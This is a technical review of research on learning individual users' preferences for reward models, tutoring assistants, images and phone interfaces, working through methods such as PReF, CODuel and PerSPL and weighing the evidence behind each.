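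Ma and colleagues also argue that their benchmark is better at identifying reward models that lead to good answers. When six reward models each picked the best of 16 answers, the rank correlation between benchmark score and answer quality was 0.26, compared with 0.09 for a test built from PRISM. With only six models, correlations this small could easily arise by chance. Also, another language model judged answer quality using the same rubrics.

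### What personalisation can damage

A reward model that adapts to one person may lose some of what it learned from everyone else. Dong and colleagues took a reward model that already did well on safety and reasoning and trained it further on individual users' choices. They then tested it on RewardBench, a general benchmark that includes comparisons of safe with unsafe answers and correct with incorrect reasoning.

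With real Reddit raters, the models' results for safety and reasoning hardly changed, and neither did their accuracy at predicting the raters' choices. With the simulated users of P-SOUPS and PersonalLLM, the models became much better at predicting the users' choices but up to 20% worse at safety and reasoning. Cheng and colleagues found with their simulated professions that training on narrow data can make a model forget other skills. The Reddit data caused no such loss, although they are also narrow, covering only summaries.

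The loss may therefore depend on how far adapting to a user moves the model from the preferences it started with. If so, the people who would gain most from personalisation would also face the greatest risk. Three datasets are too few to establish this, and the only real people in them were raters with similar tastes. Methods that keep the shared features fixed and adjust only a few weights might do less damage, but changing those weights could still make an unsafe answer score higher. Developers would have to test safety again after adaptation, for users with unusual tastes as well as typical ones.

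## How can more be learned from each answer?

PRISM participants often had to rate two nearly identical responses, and such ratings reveal little about the person. An assistant that chooses its own questions could learn more from the same number of answers. Knowing other people's preferences helps it choose, because a question that everyone answers the same way reveals nothing about the person answering.

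Suppose an assistant has learned from its raters that there are 20 equally common types of user. On one question, 19 types choose A and one chooses B. On another, ten types choose A and ten choose B. If people always answer as their type does, and q is the share who choose A, an answer carries on average

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

bits of information. That is 0.29 bits for the 95/5 question and 1 bit for the 50/50 question. The rare answer to the 95/5 question identifies the user's type at once, but 19 users in 20 give the common answer, which is worth only 0.07 bits. Questions that halve the remaining types find the user's type in four or five answers. Questions that single out one type at a time take about ten on average.

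Inconsistent answers reduce the information from both questions. If people go against their type 10% of the time, the 50/50 question gives 0.53 bits and the 95/5 question gives 0.12. Vote totals alone can't identify good questions, because votes also split 50/50 when each person is undecided. The assistant therefore needs data showing which rater gave each answer.

The best next question also depends on the answers so far. Once a consistent user has answered a question that splits the types into two groups of ten, another question with the same split adds nothing.

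### Asking about the least certain weights

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to find a new user's weights on shared features. Its method, PReF, learns these features, called base reward functions, from many raters who judged the same pairs of responses. It then fits the new user's weights as the reward-feature model does, but with a penalty on large weights. Before each question, PReF looks for the pair of responses whose score difference is most uncertain given the user's earlier choices.

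Let d be the list of differences between two answers on the base functions. For each pair she has already judged, let p be the probability that the current weights give to her choice. PReF computes

H = βI + Σ p(1 − p) d dᵀ

where β is the strength of the penalty, I is the identity matrix, and the sum covers the pairs she has judged. The uncertainty of a new pair is then proportional to √(dᵀH⁻¹d). It is low for pairs that resemble earlier ones and high for pairs that differ in a way she hasn't yet judged.

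The earlier user chose a brief, cold answer over a long, warm one, a difference of (1, −1) in brevity and warmth. With β = 0.1, the uncertainty for that pair was 4.5 before she chose. Her choice lowers the uncertainty to 2.6 for another pair with the same difference, but leaves it at 4.5 for a pair in which one answer is both briefer and warmer, (1, 1). PReF would therefore ask about the (1, 1) pair, because her choice there can show whether she likes brevity or dislikes warmth.

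PReF uses the raters to learn the base functions, but its rule doesn't account for how the raters' weights vary. At the start, H assigns equal uncertainty to all directions, so PReF may ask about a base function that measures correctness even if nearly everyone likes correct answers. The rule also measures uncertainty about the gap, not about the answer. If the gap could be anywhere from 5 to 9, its size is very uncertain, but the user's choice is almost certain.

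### How many answers did PReF save?

In tests with simulated users, PReF needed 15 questions chosen this way to match the accuracy it reached with more than 40 random ones. Learning from raters reduced the number of answers needed even more. A reward model trained only on one simulated user's answers needed over 500 comparisons to reach full performance, and Shenfeld and colleagues estimate that PReF needs about 25 times less data.

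One set of simulated users came from seven attributes, such as length, formality and humour. Each of 84 users had two preferences, for example for concise and humorous answers, and GPT-4o made the choices. With 5, 10 and 20 answers from a new user, PReF scored 77%, 83% and 85%. Variational preference learning scored 78%, 80% and 80%, so PReF had no advantage at five answers. (The paper calls these figures win rates in one place and a measure of ranking accuracy in another.)

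Shenfeld and colleagues also used PRISM, but replaced its participants' choices with those of GPT-4o playing the participants. They did this because PReF needs several people to judge the same pair, which PRISM's participants almost never did. According to this simulated judge, PReF's responses beat unpersonalised ones 76.7% of the time after five answers and 80.2% after ten. Responses based on instructions that the participants had written for their ideal assistant won only 61.9% of the time.

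Twenty-eight real volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT, then tested PReF. Each answered 15 questions chosen by PReF, then compared personalised answers with GPT-4o's on 15 random prompts. The personalised answers won 67% of the time (95% confidence interval: 57.4% to 76.6%). PReF had learned its base functions from the 84 simulated users, so those functions were of some use with real people.

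The study doesn't show that choosing the questions helped these volunteers, because none of them answered random questions for comparison. Like FSPO's human study, it also lacks a control in which the system uses another person's choices. Each personalised answer was a revision of GPT-4o's answer, picked from a large pool to suit the volunteer's weights, and some revisions may have been better for almost everyone. A breakdown of 25 participants shows that some preferred the personalised answers nearly every time, while others were close to indifferent. The seven attributes may not have covered what the second group cared about.

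### When the questions are part of the service

PReF's volunteers answered 15 questions before they got anything in return. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) studies a tutoring assistant that has to learn a student's preferences while helping them. The student asks 24 questions in one session. For each, the assistant shows two answers in different styles, such as a proof, a worked example or a list of steps, and the student picks one. The assistant can choose which two of six styles to compare, but not the question.

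An informative comparison may now give the student an answer she dislikes. Puech and colleagues measure this as regret, which adds up how far each of the two answers falls short of the best available one. If the best answer is worth 1 to her and the assistant shows answers worth 0.9 and 0.6, the regret is 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. Some regret is unavoidable because the assistant must show two different styles, so they report only the regret beyond that minimum.

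The CODuel method describes a student by seven weights, one for each style and one for another model's estimate of how well each style suits the question. After every session, it fits a mixture of Gaussians to the choices of all earlier students. Each Gaussian represents a common pattern of tastes and how much students vary around it. The mixture is the prior for the next student, and her choices then update the probability of each pattern and the estimate of her weights within it.

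For each pair of answers, CODuel adds the expected regret for the current question to the expected regret over the rest of the session once the student's choice is known, and it shows the pair with the lowest total. Suppose that half of all students value worked examples at 1 and proofs at 0, and the other half the reverse. Everyone values numbered steps and cheat sheets at 0.8. Showing steps with a cheat sheet has a regret of 0.4, the lowest possible for a new student, but her choice reveals nothing about her type. Showing a worked example with steps has an average regret of 0.7. If she always picks the answer she values more, her choice reveals her type, and the regret for each later question falls to 0.2. Over 24 questions, the total is 5.3 instead of 9.6. With only one question left after this one, showing steps with a cheat sheet both times would give the lower total, 0.8 instead of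 0.9.

Looking ahead lowered excess regret by only 0.5% on the simulated students used to design CODuel, compared with always showing the pair that seemed best at the time, and that difference could be chance. PReF's large saving came from having many more options, since it could choose the prompt as well as the answers. When there are six styles and the student supplies the questions, the pairs that seem best may already be informative enough.

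### A gate for misleading priors

A prior learned from earlier students can make the assistant worse if new students don't resemble them. CODuel therefore runs two learners, one that starts from the prior for each student and one that starts from scratch and learns only from that student's choices. Both predict each choice before the student makes it, but only one selects the pairs.

For each completed session, CODuel adds up

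log(probability from the learner with the prior / probability from the learner without it)

over the student's actual choices. If the learner with the prior gave a choice 70% and the other gave it 60%, that choice adds 0.15. The gate lets the learner with the prior select pairs once at least eight students have finished and the average total is more than half a standard error above zero. After 25 students with an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 4, the standard error is 0.8 and the threshold 0.4, so the gate is open. If the average fell to 0.3, it would close. CODuel checks this after every session.

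Puech and colleagues set the threshold low because the prior's advantage can be hard to detect when both answers on the screen are good. If both learners predicted equally well, the gate would still open by chance at about 31% of checks, but the prior would do little harm in that case.

One test of the gate used artificial users whose tastes had no common pattern. Without the gate, CODuel's excess regret was 13% higher than when it learned each user's tastes from scratch. With the gate, the difference could have been due to chance. In another test, the style labels were shuffled separately for each simulated student. With or without the gate, CODuel did about as well there as learning from scratch.

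However, the gate uses the prior's average performance across earlier students, so an unusual student still gets the prior if it helped the others enough, even if it doesn't suit her. To protect her, CODuel keeps a very broad Gaussian in the mixture for people unlike anyone before. Its starting weight after n sessions is at least 20/(20 + n), which is 50% after 20 sessions and about 5% after 350. Her own choices can raise that weight, but this may take more evidence when more students have come before her.

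### Which students benefited?

Puech and colleagues tested CODuel on three groups of 350 simulated students with new profiles and new topics. CODuel removed 48%, 44% and 46% of the excess regret that random pairs would have caused, compared with 30%, 27% and 28% for learning each student from scratch. This left CODuel with 23% to 26% less excess regret than learning from scratch. The advantage grew from 14% to 16% among the first quarter of students to 27% to 31% among the last quarter, as the prior improved.

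In one group, the students followed eight written profiles. The table compares CODuel with CoLSTIM, an existing method that learns each student from scratch, by the share of excess regret removed.

| Simulated student | CoLSTIM | CODuel |
|---|---|---|
| Retaking the course | 25% | 29% |
| Olympiad student | 30% | 36% |
| Lost first-year | 44% | 55% |
| Humanities graduate | 45% | 61% |
| Engineer with a deadline | 25% | 42% |
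| Self-taught programmer | 26% | 44% |
| Returning adult | 33% | 56% |
| Teacher preparing a class | 36% | 59% |

Every profile did better with CODuel, by 4 to 23 percentage points. These are averages over the students with each profile, so some students may have done worse.

Two methods that learn mainly the average student's tastes removed only 23% in this group, less than learning from scratch did. The prior also has to represent how far a new person may be from the average, as τ² does in the shrinkage example. A version of CODuel whose prior was a single narrow Gaussian had 9% to 30% more excess regret on the three groups. But on the students used for design, a single Gaussian with the right spread did as well as the full mixture.

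A language model, gpt-6-luna, made all the choices, and no real students took part. Two of the researchers judged which answer the described student would prefer in 204 comparisons. The model agreed with them 74% and 73% of the time, and they agreed with each other 70% of the time. This shows that the model interprets a profile about as well as another person would, but it doesn't show that real students who fit the profile would make the same choices.

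### Labelling answers the user has never seen

PerSPL, by Xu and colleagues, is designed to get more from the comparisons a user has already made by adding a large pool of answers with no record of who liked them. The model first learns from the user's comparisons, then predicts whether she would like each answer in the pool. It adds its confident predictions to the training data as pseudo-labels, retrains, and repeats the process.

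Each item in the pool is a single answer, so PerSPL has to compare scores across questions, which pairwise comparisons alone don't allow. To make this possible, it adds a penalty that pulls the average of the two scores in each comparison towards zero. It then estimates how often the user chose answers with a given score. With a confidence threshold of 80%, it labels an answer as liked if this estimate is above 80% and as disliked if it is below 20%, and ignores the rest.

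A pseudo-label can't contain new information about the user, because the model computes it from its existing estimate of her preferences. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that a user dislikes warmth when she only likes brevity. It will label warm answers as disliked, and training on those labels will make its wrong predictions more confident. PerSPL also estimates its confidence on the same comparisons it trained on, where it makes fewer errors than on new ones, so the threshold probably accepts too many wrong labels.

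But the pool contains information about answers. If two sets of weights fit the user's comparisons equally well, but only one divides the pool into two clearly separate groups, that one may be the better guess. This works only if people's tastes tend to follow such groups.

The gains for unseen users were very small. The table shows pairwise accuracy with and without the pool. The HelpSteer2 users here are simulated, and the Reddit users are real.

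| Data | Her comparisons only | With pseudo-labels, scores not centred | Full PerSPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, more similar users | 71.1% | 69.7% | 71.2% |
| HelpSteer2, more varied users | 64.5% | 63.2% | 65.0% |
| Reddit, 100 comparisons per rater | 69.7% | 68.6% | 70.1% |
| Reddit, 150 comparisons per rater | 69.6% | 62.5% | 70.3% |

Pseudo-labels made every result worse without the penalty that centres the scores, and added at most 0.7 points with it. On Reddit, PerSPL describes each person by two weights that add up to 1, so it has only one number to learn about a new user, and the 50 comparisons she has already made may be enough to learn it. Raters in the training data gained more, between 0.6 and 1.9 points, perhaps because the pool also affects the shared functions during training.

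In Chatbot Arena, where the users are also real, PerSPL predicted 81.0% of unseen users' choices using 12 comparisons from each user. LoRe, which has the same structure but doesn't use the pool, predicted 78.4%. The test set has only 571 comparisons from raters and unseen users combined. If half are from unseen users, PerSPL predicted seven or eight more choices correctly than LoRe.

In an experiment with simulated users from PersonalLLM, Xu and colleagues found that the pool helped more when it came from the same language models as the labelled answers. They reversed 20% of the labels at random, which left more room for improvement. A pool from the same models raised accuracy by 3.2 points, averaged over raters and unseen users, compared with 0.7 points for a pool entirely from other models.

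## What has been found for images, interfaces and product choices?

Few people have judged enough chatbot answers for a model to learn their tastes well. Researchers who study images, interfaces and consumer products often have more data from each person. PRISM contains about 46 ratings of chatbot answers per person, while the 438 raters of PARA, a collection of 31,220 photographs, gave nearly 1,800 each on average.

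### More weights than questions

To learn what buyers value in a phone, a company can ask them to rate phones that differ in price, battery life, camera and other features. As in a reward-feature model, each buyer has a weight for every feature, but here market researchers choose the features in advance. With 15 features, a buyer may lose patience before she has rated enough phones to determine her weights.

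Hierarchical Bayes models need fewer questions because they estimate each buyer's weights together with how the weights vary across all buyers. The shrinkage formula does this for a single taste. With several features, the model also estimates covariances, which show whether people who care more than average about one feature tend to care more or less about another.

Suppose that the weights for battery life and camera quality both average 1, with a variance of 1. Their covariance is −0.6, so people who care a lot about the battery tend to care less about the camera. A new buyer answers one question, which concerns only battery life. Her answer suggests a weight of 3, with a noise variance of 1, so the model puts her weight for battery life halfway between 1 and 3, at 2. It also changes her weight for the camera, from 1 to

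1 + (−0.6) × (3 − 1) / (1 + 1) = 0.4

The buyer has not answered any questions about cameras. The covariance comes entirely from other buyers, none of whom has to answer questions about every feature, as long as enough of them answer questions about each pair of features. For a buyer who cares about both features, the estimate will be wrong until she answers a question about cameras.

### From phones to photographs

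In *Undertone*, Jadhav, Beriwala and Kim (2026) use the same approach to predict how much a person will like an image. They list Greg Allenby and Peter Rossi's 1998 article on differences between consumers as one of the approach's precedents.

Their features come mainly from six vision-language models, which process images as well as text. Each model rates an image from 1 to 10, and the method records the probability-weighted average rating and the model's internal state just before it answers. Three other image models supply more features. After compression, 391 numbers describe each image, one of which is a constant.

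For every rater, the method fits 391 weights that predict the rater's scores. It then calculates the average of these weights, μ, and their covariance, Σ. If a new user gives ratings y to images with features X, and σ² is the noise variance, her estimated weights are

ŵ = (Σ⁻¹ + XᵀX/σ²)⁻¹ (Σ⁻¹μ + Xᵀy/σ²)

With a single feature that always equals 1, this reduces to the shrinkage formula. Before she rates anything, her weights equal μ, so the model predicts the average taste. The prior for photographs comes from 219 raters, who can differ from their average in at most 218 independent directions. Her ratings can hardly move her weights in any other direction, so a few ratings only need to show which of the known differences between people apply to her.

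The test in *What Do Vision-Language Models Encode for Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment?* (Ryu and Yanaka, 2026) uses 200 people from PARA. For each person, a model learns from 10 or 100 of their ratings and predicts their ratings of 50 other photographs. The measure is the rank correlation between predicted and actual ratings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Ryu and Yanaka calculate it separately for each person, because a correlation over everyone's ratings together can rise when a model only learns who gives high ratings.

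Jadhav and colleagues also tested 200 people from LAPIS, a collection of 11,723 rated artworks. Everyone in these tests is a real person whose ratings were not used to build the prior. The percentages in the table are rough conversions to pairwise accuracy that assume normally distributed ratings and predictions.

| Test group | No ratings from the user | 10 ratings | 100 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
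| Photographs, 200 people | 0.640 (73%) | 0.648 (73%) | 0.676 (74%) |
| Photographs, the 50 people who agree least with the average | 0.457 (66%) | 0.473 (66%) | 0.524 (68%) |
| Artworks, 200 people | 0.421 (64%) | 0.532 (69%) | 0.627 (72%) |

For photographs, ten ratings improved predictions by less than half a percentage point on this conversion, and 100 ratings by about a point and a half. For artworks, the gains were about four points with ten ratings and eight with 100. Ten ratings can also contain more information than ten pairwise comparisons, because they can order as many as 45 pairs of images.

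### What did the other raters contribute?

Jadhav and colleagues also fitted each person's weights without the prior. For photographs, the correlation was 0.325 with ten ratings and 0.606 with 100. The prior alone reached 0.640, so other people's ratings were more useful than 100 of a person's own. For artworks, ten ratings with the prior did almost as well as 100 without it (0.532 against 0.554). These results are much clearer evidence than the text datasets provide that other people's preferences can replace most of the ratings a real person would otherwise have to give.

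Some of the saving comes from knowing the average taste and some from knowing how people differ. To separate the two, Jadhav and colleagues replaced Σ with a version that treats all directions alike. They attribute this approach to Jian Ren and colleagues, who introduced the task of predicting one person's image ratings in 2017 and fitted each person's departures from a general model. With 100 ratings of photographs, the replacement lowered the correlation by 0.021, more than half of the 0.037 that those ratings had added. This supports the claim that training on labelled raters can teach a model how people differ. However, the comparison covers only the case of 100 ratings of photographs, and knowing how people differ could matter more with ten ratings or with artworks.

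Their study also has a control that the human studies of FSPO and PReF lack. When the researchers replaced a user's 100 ratings with ratings of the same photographs by other people drawn at random, the correlation fell by 0.051, to below the level of the prior alone. Replacing them with the average ratings lowered it by 0.038, to about the level of the prior alone. The improvement therefore depended on having the right person's ratings. But the substitute ratings came from a mixture of people, so this doesn't show what would happen with one other person's ratings.

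### Shared and individual taste

To separate shared taste from individual taste, Ryu and Yanaka fitted the same linear model to the same images twice, once with one person's ratings and once with the average ratings. They then measured how well each version predicted that person's other ratings. The table gives the rank correlations for features from Qwen3-VL 4B, a vision-language model.

| Images | 10 own ratings | 10 average ratings | 100 own ratings | 100 average ratings |
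|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 0.401 | 0.447 | 0.611 | 0.603 |
| Artworks | 0.390 | 0.338 | 0.568 | 0.420 |

With ten photographs, other people's average ratings predicted a person's taste better than the person's own ratings did, probably because averaging about 25 ratings removes most of the noise that remains in one person's ten ratings. With 100 photographs, the two predicted about equally well. For artworks, a person's own ratings worked better with both ten and 100 examples. Ryu and Yanaka found the same pattern in the other four models they tested.

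Preferences learned from one kind of art may also transfer poorly to another. When Ryu and Yanaka trained the model on a person's ratings of figurative works and tested it on abstract ones, or the reverse, its predictions became much worse. A new user might therefore have to rate some examples of each kind, even if ten ratings would be enough for one kind.

The usual method in this field relies heavily on shared taste. For example, *XPASS-Vis* (2026) starts with a network trained on everyone's ratings and ends by fine-tuning it on 100 of a user's own. Networks of this kind, trained on PARA itself, still predict PARA ratings better than *Undertone* does. In an older test with 40 raters, the best of them reached 0.739 with 100 ratings, compared with 0.678 for *Undertone*. But in figures from Jadhav and colleagues, ten personal ratings raised one such network's correlation by only 0.0003, and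 100 raised it by only 0.014. Its accuracy came almost entirely from modelling average taste well, much as training on PRISM itself helped more than personalising did.

A good model of average taste may work only for the kind of images it was trained on. Ryu and Yanaka trained PIAA-ICI, the network that scored 0.739, on photographs and then fine-tuned it on 100 of each person's ratings of artworks. It reached a correlation of only 0.206. *Undertone*'s prior for artworks reached more than twice that without using any personal ratings.

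### Disagreement that researchers add

Chen and colleagues tested PAL, their prototype method, on people's choices between generated images. In one experiment, they added disagreement to Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of real people's choices, by tinting the images and simulating a preference for red tones in one group of users and blue in the other. With the strongest tinting, they report an accuracy of 95.2% for PAL and 75.4% for a population model.

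On the natural choices in Pick-a-Pic, PAL correctly predicted 70.5% for known raters, compared with 68.0% for PickScore, an existing population model. These figures exclude test pairs that also appeared in PickScore's training data, on which PickScore scored 74.2%. PAL's 2.5-point lead is weak evidence that personalisation helped, because a version of PAL with a single prototype, which gives everyone the same scores, also did better than PickScore. People in this dataset rarely disagreed about the same pair, so PAL had few individual tastes to learn.

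### Twenty people and the same 600 pairs

People seem to disagree more about interfaces. In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2026) used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to generate four phone screen designs for each of 100 descriptions. Twenty people judged all 600 pairs of designs, six per description. They rated one design in each pair as better or much better than the other, and could not call a tie.

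The raters ranged from students who had taken an introductory course in interface design to people who did design work in their jobs. *DesignPref* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2025), an earlier paper by the same researchers, describes its raters, who appear to be the same group, as professional designers. Either way, the raters knew more about design than most users do.

Two raters chose the same design 62.4% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for complete agreement, was 0.25. Raters agreed most about forms (72%) and least about screens such as logins, cameras and media players (54% to 57%).

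Thirteen of the raters later explained their choices on 106 pairs that had split the group almost evenly. They disagreed about dark versus light themes and simple versus more complete screens. They also prioritized qualities differently, so two people who both liked images could still disagree because one cared more about readability and the other about polish.

These explanations suggest that the differences last. The researchers repeatedly split the design descriptions into two halves and measured each person's emphasis in both. The correlation between the halves was 0.92 for readability against polish and 0.84 for simplicity against completeness, but only 0.53 for light against dark themes. The raters also kept 92.7% of their earlier choices when they wrote their explanations, but they could see those choices at the time, so this figure probably overstates their consistency.

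### A new user as a mixture of earlier ones

The method of Peng and colleagues describes a new user by how closely she resembles each earlier user. It starts with equal weights for all earlier users. Each time she makes a choice, it multiplies each earlier user's weight by the probability that that user would have made the same choice, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

Suppose there are two earlier users, Ana and Ben, each with a weight of 0.5. The new user picks a dark screen over a light one. The model predicts that Ana would make this choice with 80% probability and Ben with 20%, so Ana's weight rises to 0.8 and Ben's falls to 0.2. The model then predicts the new user's choice on another pair, which resembles one where Ana slightly preferred the right-hand design and Ben strongly preferred the left. A slight preference counts as 1 and a strong one as 2, positive for the left and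 negative for the right. With equal weights, the score would be 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 2 = 0.5, favouring the left. With the new weights, it is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 2 = −0.4, favouring the right.

The method combines the 100 earlier pairs that look most similar, giving closer matches more influence. It therefore needs no list of design features and can score screens that nobody has judged.

It chooses questions to reduce the entropy of the weights, which is high when many earlier users remain plausible matches. For each possible question, it calculates the expected entropy after the answer, then asks the question with the lowest value. This is the same approach as in the example with 20 types of user, but with real people in place of the types.

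### How much did eight choices add?

Peng and colleagues treated each of the 20 raters in turn as the new user and the other 19 as earlier users. They used the new user's existing answers to up to eight questions to predict 120 other choices. The table shows the average accuracy.

| Method | Choices from the new user | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of earlier users | 8 | 62.05% |
| Mixture of earlier users, all weighted equally | 0 | 61.12% |
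| Personal weights on shared visual features (VBPR) | 8 | 59.80% |
| UIClip, fully fine-tuned | 8 | 59.03% |
| UIClip, with a small part fine-tuned | 8 | 58.92% |
| GPT-5.2 with a written guide to the user's taste | 8 | 57.98% |
| GPT-5.2 with the choices in its prompt | 8 | 56.78% |
| UIClip, a general model of interface quality | 0 | 56.46% |

The mixture beat VBPR, the best alternative, by 2.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.5 to 3.8. But learning from eight of a person's choices improved the mixture's accuracy by only 0.93 points, or about 22 of the 2,400 test choices. The paper gives no confidence interval for this gain. If the predictions made with and without those eight choices differ on one test choice in ten, the standard error is at least 0.6 points, so the gain could be due to chance.

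Most of the lead existed before the new user had answered anything, and even the shared taste was hard to predict. The formula for the limits on a perfect model of one person also gives the limits on a perfect population model, if c is how often two different people agree. With c at 62.4%, a perfect population model would be right between 62.4% and 74.9% of the time, and the equally weighted mixture fell slightly below this range. Having only 360 earlier pairs from which to judge new screens was probably a greater obstacle than not knowing the individual.

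In the earlier paper, Peng and colleagues gave a model far more choices from each person. UIClip reached 60.2% accuracy when fine-tuned on 360 of a person's own comparisons, compared with 57.5% when fine-tuned on 7,200 comparisons from all 20 people. The mixture later reached a higher accuracy with no choices from the new person. The two papers may have divided the data differently, but this suggests that how a model uses other people's choices can matter more than having hundreds of additional answers from the new person.

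### Twelve new users

The researchers then recruited 12 new people. Each wrote a description of their taste, answered eight questions chosen by the method, and compared screens for 20 new requests. For each request, GPT-5.2 designed 16 screens based on the person's description. The mixture model picked one of the 16, and GPT-5.2, acting as a judge, also picked one using the description. The study also included two simpler systems.

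| System | Win rate against the other three |
|---|---|
| Screen picked by the mixture model after eight choices | 60.4% |
| Screen picked by GPT-5.2 from the written description | 50.9% |
| One screen designed from the written description | 47.5% |
| One screen designed without information about the user | 41.3% |

When the researchers resampled the participants, the mixture model came first 96.8% of the time. Its advantage over the GPT-5.2 judge was less consistent across requests. It did better on 12 of the 20 requests, and if each result were a coin flip, it would do better on at least 12 a quarter of the time.

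Peng and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the eight choices. Their offline results make this doubtful, because the mixture was nearly as accurate with equal weights. The mixture may have picked better screens because it had learned what good screens look like from the choices of 20 people with some design training. The study could have tested this by adding a fifth system that used the mixture with equal weights. Without that comparison, it shows that participants liked the results of learning from other people's choices, but it doesn't show that eight choices were enough to learn each participant's taste.

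### When do a person's own choices help most?

Personal ratings helped most where people disagreed strongly. They helped more with artworks than with photographs, more for people with unusual tastes in photographs than for others, and more with tinted images than with the originals. The comparison between people with unusual tastes and others, made within PARA, is the most informative because the photographs and the rating scale were the same. With 100 ratings, the gain was 0.067 for the 50 people who agreed least with the average and 0.037 for the main group. Careless rating alone can't explain why those 50 disagreed with the average, because their own ratings would then not have helped.

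But disagreement among raters does not by itself ensure that a few examples will help much. The interface raters disagreed a great deal, and eight choices still added less than a point. That test had only 19 earlier users, and each choice showed only which design the rater preferred and whether they preferred it by a lot. In LAPIS, by contrast, the prior came from 367 people who had each given about 500 ratings on a scale from 0 to 100.

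More examples also helped, but the number needed depended on the images. The first ten ratings produced over half of the gain from 100 for artworks, but about a fifth for photographs. Small differences between one person's taste and other people's take more ratings to distinguish from noise, so people whose tastes differ least from others' may have to supply the most examples to benefit from personalisation.

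Raters' consistency should matter for the same reason, but these experiments can't show how much, because none of them measured how often people gave the same answer when asked again without seeing their earlier one. The artwork raters may have had more distinctive tastes than the photograph raters, or they may have rated more carefully.
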